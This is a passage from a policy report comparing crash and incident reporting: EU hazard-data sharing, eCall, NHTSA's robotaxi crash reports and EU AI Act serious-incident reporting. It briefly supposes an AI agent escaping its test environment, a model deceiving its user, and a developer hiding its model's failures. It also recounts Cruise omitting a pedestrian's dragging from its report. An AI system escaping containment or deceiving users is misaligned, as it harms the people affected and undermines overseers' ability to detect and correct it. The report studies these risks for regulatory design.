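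Membership does not replace the duties in the 2013 regulation either. Csepinszky notes that signing the agreement does not change any party's legal rights or obligations. If the regulation applies to a car maker, the data it shares within the scheme must also be accessible through a national access point.

ERTICO (2026) states that the scheme's data reach the access points after members have used the data for warnings. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's finding that little private data can be found there. Neither source resolves the discrepancy, but the scheme may have published more since the member states reported in March 2025, or the access points may list the finished warnings under a road authority's name.

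### Scale and evidence of use

ERTICO puts the membership at more than 30 partners, including car makers, technology companies and road authorities. They recorded 4.7 million events in one month of 2025. It is unclear how many separate hazards this represents, because 200 cars slipping on the same bridge could count as 200 events or one, depending on whether ERTICO counts reports before or after an aggregator combines them. The total also does not show how many drivers received a warning in time to slow down.

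BMW is the largest supplier for which ERTICO gives a figure. It provides data from about 8 million connected cars in Europe through the Mobility Data Space, a German exchange with funding from the federal transport ministry. The exchange signed a cooperation agreement with Data for Road Safety in February 2026. BMW, Mercedes-Benz, a Volkswagen subsidiary, HERE and others own shares in the company that runs the exchange, so the competing car makers jointly own part of the channel they use to share data.

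There is better evidence of operational use for this data than for most data on the access points. National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and main roads, confirms in a procurement notice, *ITEP1124* (2026), that it already uses the scheme's near-real-time vehicle data in a programme of digital services for drivers. ERTICO's announcement, *Data for Road Safety publishes its first Impact Report*, refers to results in Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Finland, Austria and the United Kingdom but gives no figures.

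*Data Sharing in a connected ecosystem for safer roads* (2026), which describes a congress session involving the scheme's partners, says the impact report confirms faster response times and better detection of hazards. The partners have an interest in that conclusion, and the description does not include how much faster the responses were or what the partners compared them with.

The scheme's finances are also unsettled. In November 2025, more than eight years after the task force began, Csepinszky told a Swiss audience that the partners still needed a business model to sustain the exchange and had not yet agreed on how to measure data quality. Exchanging data for free avoids arguments over price, but someone still has to pay for servers, data cleaning and staff.

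### After the five-year contract

According to fleet.ie's *Data for Road Safety moves from ‘Proof of Concept’ to long-term deployment*, the 2020 agreement had a five-year term. It should therefore have expired around October 2025, but the exchange continued. Csepinszky presented the agreement's rules as current in November 2025, and ERTICO described a multi-party contract as "in force" in February 2026.

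National Highways also renewed its subscription. On 31 December 2025 it signed a contract with ERTICO for all of 2026, at £8,700 before tax. Members may exchange data without charge, but they pay to take part. The fee is small for a national road operator, so the renewal shows continued interest but is only weak evidence of how much the data are worth.

None of these sources states whether the partners extended the old agreement or signed a new one. HERE has announced a "renewed and extended" agreement, but it describes the 2019 and 2020 trial as the preceding phase, so the announcement probably concerns the 2020 signing. Some form of the agreement most likely remains in force on similar terms, but its new end date, if it has one, is unclear. This uncertainty is a risk for a road authority that plans to install fewer sensors because cars now supply the data.

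### Safety ratings that reward sharing

Euro NCAP, an independent programme that tests new cars and awards them up to five stars, has given manufacturers a commercial reason to share hazard data. Its ratings are voluntary, but car makers advertise good results. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that its 2026 test rules would cover local hazard warnings when assessing systems that help drivers keep to a safe speed. Manufacturers would have to share hazard data as a prerequisite.

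Highways News' *DFRS and Euro NCAP join forces for safer roads in Europe* reports that a car maker must share hazard information to earn the points for this element. The congress session's description also refers to points, available from January 2026. A manufacturer can therefore decline to share and try to make up the points elsewhere, although Euro NCAP's announcement could be read to mean that a car maker which shares nothing gets no rating at all. None of the three sources gives the number of points, so the strength of the incentive is uncertain.

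Euro NCAP accepts data sent through a manufacturer's servers as well as messages sent directly between vehicles, and recommends using both. It encourages manufacturers to use the Data for Road Safety scheme for the first method, and to fill in a form for each type of hazard a car covers, declaring that the scheme receives, uses and processes their data. The form can show that a feed exists, but not whether the manufacturer held back half of its reports.

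The incentive has attracted at least one new data supplier, HAAS Alert, an American company that warns drivers about emergency vehicles and roadside crews. According to AutoTechInsight's *HAAS Alert joins Europe's Data for Road Safety initiative*, the only other active providers under the Euro NCAP guidelines when it joined were two car makers, BMW and Škoda. The scheme has more than 30 partners.

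That count comes from HAAS Alert itself, and other companies may supply data without meeting the Euro NCAP guidelines. Mercedes-Benz, for example, mentions its own contribution to the scheme in ERTICO's announcement. Even so, probably far fewer car makers regularly supply data than have signed the agreement. The rating could change this over the next few years, as manufacturers release new models and want five stars for them.

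The incentive may also help companies that process the data. HERE says the Mobility Data Space lets it offer car makers hazard alerts that fully meet Euro NCAP's requirements. In 2020, HERE argued that service providers need a business model to keep investing. The rating now gives them a service to sell without a legal mandate.

### The revision of the 2013 regulation

The European Commission began revising the regulation with a workshop in December 2024 and in 2025 ordered a study of costs and benefits. According to TML's *Safety-related traffic information*, the consultancies TML, Ramboll and Traficon are examining the roles of public authorities, road operators, map providers and car makers. TML is estimating how each policy option would affect road safety.

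In April 2026 the European Commission expected to adopt the new rules in the third quarter of the year. As of early December there was no sign of an adopted text, so the 2013 regulation, which is unclear about car makers, appears to remain in force.

The Commission's published aims for the revision are to clarify the wording, take account of vehicle data, define each party's role and make compliance easier to assess and enforce. These aims are compatible with either a duty on every car maker to publish the hazards its vehicles detect or a narrower duty on companies that already send warnings to drivers, which would leave the rest to contracts and safety ratings. The list of hazards might also grow, since some member states already have projects to warn of approaching emergency vehicles and the ends of traffic queues.

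The 2013 regulation requires governments to send the Commission the results of their compliance assessments every year. As the Commission revises each delegated regulation, it is replacing such separate reports with one general report every three years. This saves work, but if few companies comply with the new rules, the national reports may not show it for up to three years.

If the Commission adopted the delegated regulation, the European Parliament and the Council could still object to it. In 2019, the Commission adopted rules for systems that let vehicles and roadside equipment exchange messages directly, but after such an objection the rules never entered into force.

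## Automatic emergency calls from cars

Car makers can mostly choose whether to share hazard warnings, but EU law requires them to build an automatic emergency call system, eCall, into new models. eCall comes from the same directive as the access points and applies to the same competing companies. Emergency centres in every member state now handle eCall calls, whereas use of access-point data remains low or unmeasured. eCall has serious weaknesses, including a high rate of false alarms and dependence on mobile networks that are about to close.

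### What happens after a crash

A severe crash, usually one that sets off the airbags, triggers the call. The car dials 112, the European emergency number, and sends a short message called the minimum set of data before anyone speaks. According to the European Commission, the message gives the time, location, direction of travel and vehicle details. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1084* (2024) updated the format to include the car's two previous positions, which helps rescuers on motorways and bridges.

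A voice line then opens between the car and a dispatcher, who asks about injuries and sends help. In Finland, the dispatcher passes the case on even if nobody in the car answers. Occupants can also start a call by pressing an SOS button.

The message gives the car's location and type, but very little about what happened. The dispatcher learns the rest from talking to the occupants or from the first rescuers to arrive.

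Some manufacturers offer a second route, in which the call goes first to their own service centre. Staff there speak to the occupants and contact the public emergency centre if they think it necessary.

### Linked duties for car makers and emergency centres

The EU first tried to get eCall adopted voluntarily. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) states that the initiatives launched since 2003 had not made sufficient progress. Lawmakers therefore required member states to have their emergency centres ready by 1 October 2017, and car makers to fit eCall in new types of cars and vans from 31 March 2018. This six-month gap meant centres should have been able to answer eCalls before the first of these models went on sale.

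Under the 2015 regulation, manufacturers can get a new type of car approved for sale in the European Union only if they demonstrate that it has a permanently installed emergency call system that approval authorities can test. Article 5 also requires the car to warn its occupants if a critical failure would prevent a call.

Emergency centres must be able to receive the message and present it to the dispatcher "clearly and understandably", and each member state must name an authority to assess whether they do. *Decision No 585/2014/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) restricts the data to emergency response and related purposes. The 2015 regulation also prohibits constant tracking of cars. A manufacturer therefore discloses little that a rival could use.

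The 2018 rule covered only new vehicle types, so manufacturers could keep selling older models without eCall. The system has therefore spread slowly. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, estimates that about one in eight Finnish cars and vans have it.

### Rising call numbers and frequent false alarms

In its April 2026 analysis, the European Commission reported that eCall was operational in all member states and that the number of calls was rising steadily. Member states counted 658,392 eCalls in 2023, the latest EU total, according to the Commission's *Effectiveness of the implementation of the single European emergency number '112'* (2024). That was 56% more than in 2021 and about 0.4% of the 176 million calls to 112 in 2023.

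Call numbers alone say little about benefit, because many calls come from people who don't need help. In the Basque Country, SOS Deiak's *eCALL ESTADISTIKA 2025* records 3,741 eCalls in 2025, of which 3,381, or 90%, came from the button. The most detailed figures on false alarms come from Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*, a study for Traficom, and from the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025), which covers the United Kingdom:

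| Type of call | False in Finland, April 2021 to September 2025 | False in the UK, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All eCalls | 80.6% | About two thirds |
| Button | 94.0% | About three quarters |
| Automatic | 55.3% | About one third |
| Through a car maker's service centre | 1.9% | No figure |

Finland and the UK define a false alarm differently, which may explain part of the gap between their figures. In Finland, a call is false if it leads to no official task and the centre doesn't classify it as a real emergency. The UK figures depend on whether the operator passed the call to the emergency services.

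Many of the false calls are mistakes. Mesimäki and colleagues found that most of the false button calls in Finland lasted less than 20 seconds, which suggests people pressed the button by accident and noticed quickly. Dispatchers also described calls from new owners trying out the button, from cars on their way to dealerships and from parked cars hit by snow ploughs. In *Spoiler Alert*, Reed (2025) attributes false alarms in the UK to poor button placement, system faults and other causes.

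Each false call takes little of a dispatcher's time, and the Finnish dispatchers did not yet see the number of false calls as a problem. Rescue workers were more concerned, because if nobody can confirm that a call is false, a unit goes out, sometimes at high speed over a long distance, which puts the crew and other drivers at risk.

The car makers' service centres filter out most false alarms. Only 8.1% of Finnish eCalls came through them, but these calls accounted for 45% of the eCall cases in which the authorities sent help. But dispatchers told Mesimäki and colleagues that such calls could arrive late, sometimes from abroad, after other people had already reported the crash. The data message also usually fails to reach the emergency centre's computer system. The 1.9% covers only calls that the service centres passed on, so it doesn't measure how many real emergencies they wrongly screened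 out.

### How much time the calls save

The European Commission has forecast that eCall could speed up emergency response by 40% in towns and 50% in the countryside. No EU-wide measurement confirms this. Trafa (2024), Sweden's transport analysis agency, looked for evaluations of eCall's effects and noted a lack of evidence-based studies. It also made its own rough comparison and, according to a summary by Mesimäki and colleagues, found no clear difference in response times between automatic and other reports of traffic accidents.

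The Finnish study comes closest to measuring how much time eCall saves. Mesimäki and colleagues took crashes that a car had reported automatically and a person had reported later, and treated the interval between the two calls as the time saved. Among crashes with injuries or deaths, eCall saved less than five minutes in 92%, five to 30 minutes in 6.4%, and more than 30 minutes in 1.6%.

They then estimated how many lives this had saved. Between 2019 and 2023, cars in direct contact with the emergency centres automatically reported about 751 crashes. Of these, about 33 caused serious injuries and about eight were fatal. eCall saved at least five minutes in roughly three of these serious or fatal crashes, which left an estimated 2.9 people seriously injured. Among people who die in Finnish crashes, about 36% do not die immediately, and the researchers assumed that the same share of the 2.9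 owed their survival to faster help:

2.9 × 0.36 ≈ 1.0 life saved.

The researchers calculated this figure and did not identify any particular crash in which eCall prevented a death. The last step is the weakest, because it applies a share observed among people who died to people who were injured. The estimate could also be too low, because the comparison misses crashes on empty roads where eCall brings help before anyone else notices and nobody makes a second call. eCall should matter most in those crashes. The figure also excludes calls through car makers' service centres, and including them could raise it to 1.8 at most.

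Even with those corrections, the benefit in Finland has been small so far, because few cars had the equipment and other people usually report serious crashes within minutes. About 15% of the fatal crashes that eCall did not report involved a delay of more than five minutes. Mesimäki and colleagues expect eCall to save about ten lives in total between 2019 and 2035 as more cars carry it.

### Cars that outlast their mobile networks

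The original eCall works only over 2G and 3G networks, which operators plan to phase out between 2025 and 2030. Cars often stay on the road longer than that. Since 1 January 2026, the law has required existing emergency centres to handle calls over 4G and 5G as well, and to keep supporting the older networks as long as any still operate in their country.

It is unclear how many centres met the deadline. In 2024 the European Commission concluded from national plans that emergency communications over the newer networks should be possible in every member state by 2027, so some countries might be late. Governments had to report on their progress by 1 April 2026, but the Commission's April 2026 analysis gives no results and still describes the upgrade as ongoing. Seven member states take part in X-HeERO, an EU-funded project that supports the upgrade.

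New vehicles are switching to 4G and 5G eCall at about the same time. According to Mesimäki and colleagues, it is mandatory for new vehicle types from 2026 and for all new cars and vans from 2027. Mandatory use of the latest version of the technical standards was postponed to 1 January 2027 to give the industry time (IGARR, 2025).

Neither change helps a car that can use only the old networks. Finland has already closed 3G, and its 2G licences run until the end of 2029. Mesimäki and colleagues estimate that the share of Finnish cars and vans with a working eCall will fall from about 23% to 14% when 2G closes. For Sweden, Trafa estimated that such failures would lead to one to four deaths and 10 to 32 serious injuries between 2028 and 2032, on worst-case assumptions. In the UK, Reed expects 2G to close by 2033 at the latest and older systems to stop working unless owners can have them replaced.

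A fixed standard let any new car call any emergency centre in the EU, but it also tied millions of vehicles to one generation of technology. The operator of an access point can change its software without recalling any cars.

### Why eCall reached operational use

It is useful to compare emergency calls with hazard warnings from the same manufacturers, but the two schemes differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters. The Finnish figures give some indication of this.

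eCall's most important feature is probably that it has a designated recipient. An emergency centre must handle the calls it receives, whereas nobody has to take data from an access point. Finnish authorities sent help in 92.3% of the eCall cases they judged valid, close to the 96% for road accidents reported by other means. eCall also added a source of information to a working service that had long had dispatchers and ambulances.

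Automatic calls don't depend on a decision by people in the car, who may be unconscious, or, on the direct route, by the manufacturer. They also produce fewer false alarms than calls made with the button. The check before sale gives manufacturers a strong reason to comply, because they have far more to lose from a delayed model than from a national inspection that may never take place. The failure of the voluntary approach suggests that compulsion mattered, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the legal duty and how much from the check.

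The small fixed message seems to matter less. It makes calls from competing brands comparable and limits the data they reveal, but Finnish authorities act on many calls whose data never reach the centre's system. In the UK, Reed found that the emergency services do not fully use the message even when they have it.

### Which features an AI incident report could share

A law can easily name one authority to receive reports of AI incidents, but equipping that authority to act on them is harder. An emergency dispatcher can send an ambulance, but an AI regulator needs staff who can investigate a model and powers to have it changed or withdrawn.

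Part of an AI incident report could have a fixed format. A first alert might state the developer, the model, the time of discovery, whether the harm is continuing and whom to call. The cause and severity of the incident would not fit into so few fields, but they could be discussed afterwards. eCall similarly sends the basic facts of a crash immediately and leaves details such as cause and severity to a conversation.

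Sending reports automatically would suit only some AI incidents. Software can detect that a service has failed or that someone has copied a model's files without permission, much as an airbag sensor detects a crash. It can't reliably tell whether a chatbot's advice contributed to a death, or whether a model deceived its user or merely made a mistake. Such judgements may take weeks and depend on facts outside the company's systems.

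Automatic detection is even harder when incidents are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's models handle 100 million conversations a day, ten of which involve a serious incident. A detector that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 of the others would send about 1,000 false reports a day, so 99% of its reports would be false. The developer's staff would have to screen them, much as the car makers' service centres do. That would save the regulator work, but it would add delay and let the company decide what the regulator sees. Unlike a car maker, which has little reason to hide a customer's crash from an ambulance service, an AI developer may have a lot to lose by reporting its own model's failure.

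Regulators could copy part of the check that cars go through before sale by requiring AI developers to send a test report, name the people who decide what to report and work through a simulated incident before releasing a model. This would show whether the reporting channel works and whether staff know how to use it. However, a drill can cover only the kinds of AI incident that somebody has already thought of, whereas engineers can reproduce the forces that trigger crash sensors in a laboratory.

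## Crash reports from competing driverless-car developers in the United States

The United States already requires companies that automate driving, a group of competing AI developers, to report incidents on a standard form. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, introduced the requirement in its Standing General Order of June 2021. Like an emergency centre that receives eCalls, NHTSA is a designated recipient that can act on what it receives. It uses the reports to decide what to investigate, and it can get unsafe vehicles off the road. However, the reports are a poor guide to which company's cars are safest, and in 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise omitted the most damaging fact about a crash from its report.

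### Who must report, and when

The order binds only the companies it names, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They include car makers such as Ford and BMW, robotaxi developers such as May Mobility and Pony.ai, and suppliers such as Nvidia. Naming companies avoids the uncertainty in Europe's hazard-warning rules over who counts as a "service provider", but NHTSA has to amend the order to add newcomers.

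The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and control speed while a human driver watches the road. A crash can be reportable if either system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The window allows for the time a driver needs to take over, so a crash can still be reportable if the system hands back control just before impact.

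The company's deadline runs from the day it receives notice of the crash. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines notice as information from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not the company has verified it. This third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several requirements:

| Event | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
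|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| Airbag deployment | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Five days | Five days, automated driving only |
| Less serious crash with automated driving | Monthly, whatever the damage | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
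| No crashes in a month | Monthly report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the most noteworthy crashes, so the shorter deadline had gained it little.

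NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026 and left it unchanged. The Office of Management and Budget, which vets federal forms, last approved the order's reporting form in March 2023, for three years. Companies do not have to answer a federal form that lacks a valid approval, so NHTSA applied in May 2026 to reinstate the approval for another three years. Most of the 14 comments it received supported an extension, but many proposed changes. The agency declined to require reports of near misses, independent verification or total mileage. The order itself runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

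### From the form to an investigation

Companies report through a web portal and must complete every field. The fields cover the vehicle's make and model, the type of road, what the vehicle hit, how it was moving beforehand, the worst injury and the state of the airbags. Companies must also state whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions in which its system is meant to work, and describe the crash in a free-text narrative. A company that files a late, incomplete or untruthful report can be fined up to $27,874 per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

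Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 separate crashes with automated driving engaged between July 2021 and June 2025, or about 370 a year. The agency now expects about 5,425 a year, more than 14 times as many, along with 3,704 crashes involving driver assistance. It says the driver-assistance figure matches the reports it has received under the new rules. Robotaxi fleets have grown quickly, but the automated-driving figure is an estimate of future paperwork and could turn out too high.

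Including updates, NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year. It assumes that an analyst will screen three quarters of them in 15 minutes each and spend two hours on each of the rest:

9,574 × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 2) ≈ 6,582 hours.

That takes three or four full-time analysts and costs about $708,000 a year. Companies spend roughly two hours on each report, which costs them about $2.4 million a year in total. A reporting channel for more than 100 companies can therefore be fairly cheap to run, although these figures exclude the cost of any follow-up investigation.

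The screening is an operational use because it helps NHTSA decide which crashes to pursue. The agency says reports on driver assistance have informed "numerous" investigations, but does not give a number. In October 2024, for example, it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system after finding four reports of crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

In other cases the role of the crash reports is less clear. NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot after the driver assistance software was involved in five crashes into stopped vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The order names comma.ai, but NHTSA also draws on owner complaints, police reports and the press, which also makes it hard to credit a particular recall to the crash reports.

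NHTSA also publishes the data every month as spreadsheets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* describes the order as the only national source of data on crashes involving self-driving vehicles. Journalists also use the data, as in CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026), which relied on it for a count that Tesla itself had not announced.

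### Crashes that the manufacturer does not hear about

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxis have many sensors, and their operators monitor them closely. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, and some send their manufacturers very little data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better equipment may report more crashes for that reason alone.

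On 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car in Philadelphia at 72 mph, and two people died. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, Ford first heard of the crash a month later, when investigators contacted it (NTSB, 2026).

Ford's systems had recorded parts of the event. Two seconds after the crash, the car began an automatic emergency call, much like an eCall. The call data showed that the airbags had deployed, but not whether driver assistance was on. A separate data programme had recorded hands-free driving until 23 seconds before the impact but did not record the crash itself, so neither record was enough on its own to identify a reportable crash.

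Ford filed 35 reports on driver assistance between July 2021 and December 2025. Sixteen came from drivers or their representatives, and at most two came from data sent by the car. WHDH, a Boston television station, reported that Tesla systems were involved in 273 of the 367 driver-assistance crashes in the first release of data, which covered about nine months. Tesla had many cars on the road and receives a lot of data from them, so its higher count is weak evidence that its system was more dangerous.

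The NTSB concluded in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) that the database probably misses some driver-assistance crashes. It recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, proposed requiring any manufacturer able to monitor its vehicles to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source, but even a broad definition does not require a company to look for crashes.

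The same problem could arise with AI incidents. A developer that searches its records for harmful model behaviour will find more to report than one that waits for complaints.

### Ten crashes, two crashes and no mileage

The form does not ask how many vehicles a company operates or how far they travel. Suppose company A reports ten crashes and company B reports two. If A's cars drove 20 million miles, the comparison depends entirely on how far B's cars drove:

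| B's mileage | A's crashes per million miles | B's crashes per million miles | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 | 2.0 | B, by a factor of 4 |
| 4 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 10 million | 0.5 | 0.2 | A, by a factor of 2.5 |

The reports would be identical in all three cases, so someone who saw only the reports could not rank the companies.

Even when the mileage is known, two crashes are too few for a firm conclusion. In the first row, B's rate is four times A's. But if the two companies had the same underlying risk and crashes happened at random, B would still have at least two of the 12 crashes about 11% of the time. The type of driving also matters, because a million miles on quiet suburban streets are easier to drive safely than a million in a city centre.

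For driver assistance there is a second unknown, the share of crashes that the company detects:

reported crashes = miles driven × crashes per mile × share detected and reported.

The form supplies only the number of crashes. A rise in reports could mean that a system has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that its manufacturer has become better at detecting crashes. Counts from before and after the 2025 amendment are also harder to compare, because minor collisions that used to be reportable may no longer be.

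Outsiders therefore have to find the mileage elsewhere. TechSpot divided a figure of about 250,000 miles from a Tesla investor call by four reported robotaxi crashes to get roughly one crash every 62,500 miles. With so few crashes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 24,000 to 230,000 miles per crash. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which makes it easier for researchers to compare its cars with human drivers. CleanTechnica's *How Many Robotaxis Are Crashing?* (2025) lists crashes by company without such figures and concludes that nobody can tell whether the numbers are good or bad.

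NHTSA accepts this limitation. In an early summary, it warned that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric", partly because several companies might report the same crash. The agency now describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This defence is reasonable because a single crash can reveal a defect however far the fleet has driven. But without the fleet's mileage, analysts screening the reports can't tell whether a company's crash rate is rising.

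The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, argues that the missing context limits the data's usefulness. Robotaxi operators could probably supply a monthly mileage total easily, because they track every vehicle. Manufacturers of private cars would find it harder, because they would need to know how far customers drove with driver assistance switched on. For a chatbot, the equivalent of mileage might be the number of conversations, broken down by type of task.

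### What companies can keep from the public

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. NHTSA sees all three in full and withholds them from the public until its chief counsel rules on the request. The company must mark the specific passages of the narrative it considers confidential, and the agency asks it to keep these narrow.

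An analysis by the news site Electrek, cited by TechSpot, found that Tesla redacted its reports so heavily that they gave almost no insight into most of its crashes. Waymo released more complete data. Unredacted fields can still show that a car hit a cyclist at a junction, but not why. If the software version is also missing, researchers can't check whether crashes became rarer after an update.

Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law prevents it from releasing protected business information, although it will keep reviewing what companies have marked as confidential. Redaction mainly harms outside research and public scrutiny, but an omission from the original report is more serious because it can also mislead NHTSA.

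### Cruise's report on a pedestrian collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the collision threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the robotaxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet along the road. She survived with serious injuries.

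Cruise's first report to NHTSA, which was due within one day under the rules of the time, described the collision but left out the dragging. So did its ten-day update. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, so haste does not explain the omission. At those meetings, Cruise relied on a video to show what had happened. A poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing all of it, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

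California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, revealed the omission. The department said Cruise had shown it footage only up to the first stop, and that it had learned about the rest from another government agency. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled the software in 950 cars.

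In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and accept closer supervision. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution. Quinn Emanuel had earlier found no proof of deliberate deception and blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators. The admission is stronger evidence than that finding because Cruise made it in a criminal case.

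California's utilities regulator imposed a further $112,500, bringing the penalties to about $2.1 million. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise far more, since it could no longer run a driverless service in its home city. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. CleanTechnica attributes the shutdown to the accident, while General Motors cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

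Cruise could have completed every fixed field correctly and still misled NHTSA, because the form covers events after a crash only in the narrative. The agency could add a question about whether the vehicle moved again after the impact, which would have helped here because a false "no" is easier to prove than a misleading omission. But the important fact in the next unusual crash may be one that no field covers. Forms for AI incidents have the same problem, and California's AI reporting law also asks for a short description in the developer's own words.

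A stronger safeguard is to obtain the evidence along with the company's account. For a robotaxi, this would mean the complete video and driving data for every serious crash, including the minutes afterwards. For an AI model, it might mean the relevant conversation or a log of the model's actions. This evidence would matter even more when, unlike in the Cruise case, nobody outside the company witnessed the incident.

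## Serious-incident reports to the EU's AI Office

Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. As with NHTSA's crash reports, competing companies report to an authority that can investigate and fine them. But a crash is easier to recognise than an AI incident, and the EU rules leave developers more room to decide whether an event was serious enough to report. The Commission's form also relies mostly on written explanations, which are hard to compare.

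### The duty in Article 55

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which can perform many different tasks and could cause large-scale harm across society. Under Article 55(1)(c), providers, the companies that put these models on the market, must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 only the EU and China had made such reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

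The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

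A near miss is therefore not a serious incident. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and engineers stop it before it does any damage, the Act does not require a report. DLA Piper adds that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, which has drawn criticism from industry. For example, a developer can't look up how much deleted data amounts to serious harm to property.

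### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act does not say how many days a developer has or what a report must contain. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the Commission's support, fills both gaps. The final text of July 2025, as it appears in Zacherl's online edition of the *Code of Practice* (2025), sets four deadlines for the first report:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
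|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

(A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone who copies them can run the model.)

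The time limit runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. An incident that stays open for six months would therefore require about eight documents. Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has adopted corrective measures, so the developer has considerable influence over when the updates stop. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

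Developers that have signed the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Developers that have not signed must still report without undue delay, but they have no fixed deadline.

The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches has an uncertain legal basis. Such breaches are not among the harms in the Act's definition, and under the Code's own terms, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's wording. On a strict reading, a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to property. The Code's drafters evidently took a broader view, but the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law.

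The Code is stricter than NHTSA's order in one respect. The order does not make car companies look for crashes, but the Code's signatories must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, though they largely decide how thoroughly to search. They must also make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents to them or to the authorities.

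### The Commission's template

The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the template's fields follow the information the Code requires.

The Code lists nine items. The first report must cover seven of them:

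1. the start and end dates
2. the harm and the people affected
3. the chain of events
4. the model
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement
6. the developer's response
7. any recommendations to the authorities

An analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from the developer's monitoring can follow. If the developer does not yet know something, it must say so in the report.

Only the dates and the name of the model fit easily into fixed fields. The other items need free text, although the description of the harm could include a count of victims, and that of the monitoring patterns could include statistics. The Code also lets developers adjust the level of detail to the severity of the incident, so two complete reports may differ greatly in length.

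The Commission issued the template as PDF and Word files, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). There appears to be no machine-readable version that a developer's software could send straight to an AI Office database. It is unclear how developers submit the completed form. The Commission asks companies that build products on these models to submit complaints by emailing a signed form, and it may handle incident reports similarly. Word files are adequate for a few reports a year, but not for the thousands that NHTSA receives.

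The template may also lack a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Act legal remarks that one would expect a clear indication of this, since developers report in stages, which suggests that the firm did not find one. DATEX II records avoid this problem for road closures by including version numbers.

### One invented incident

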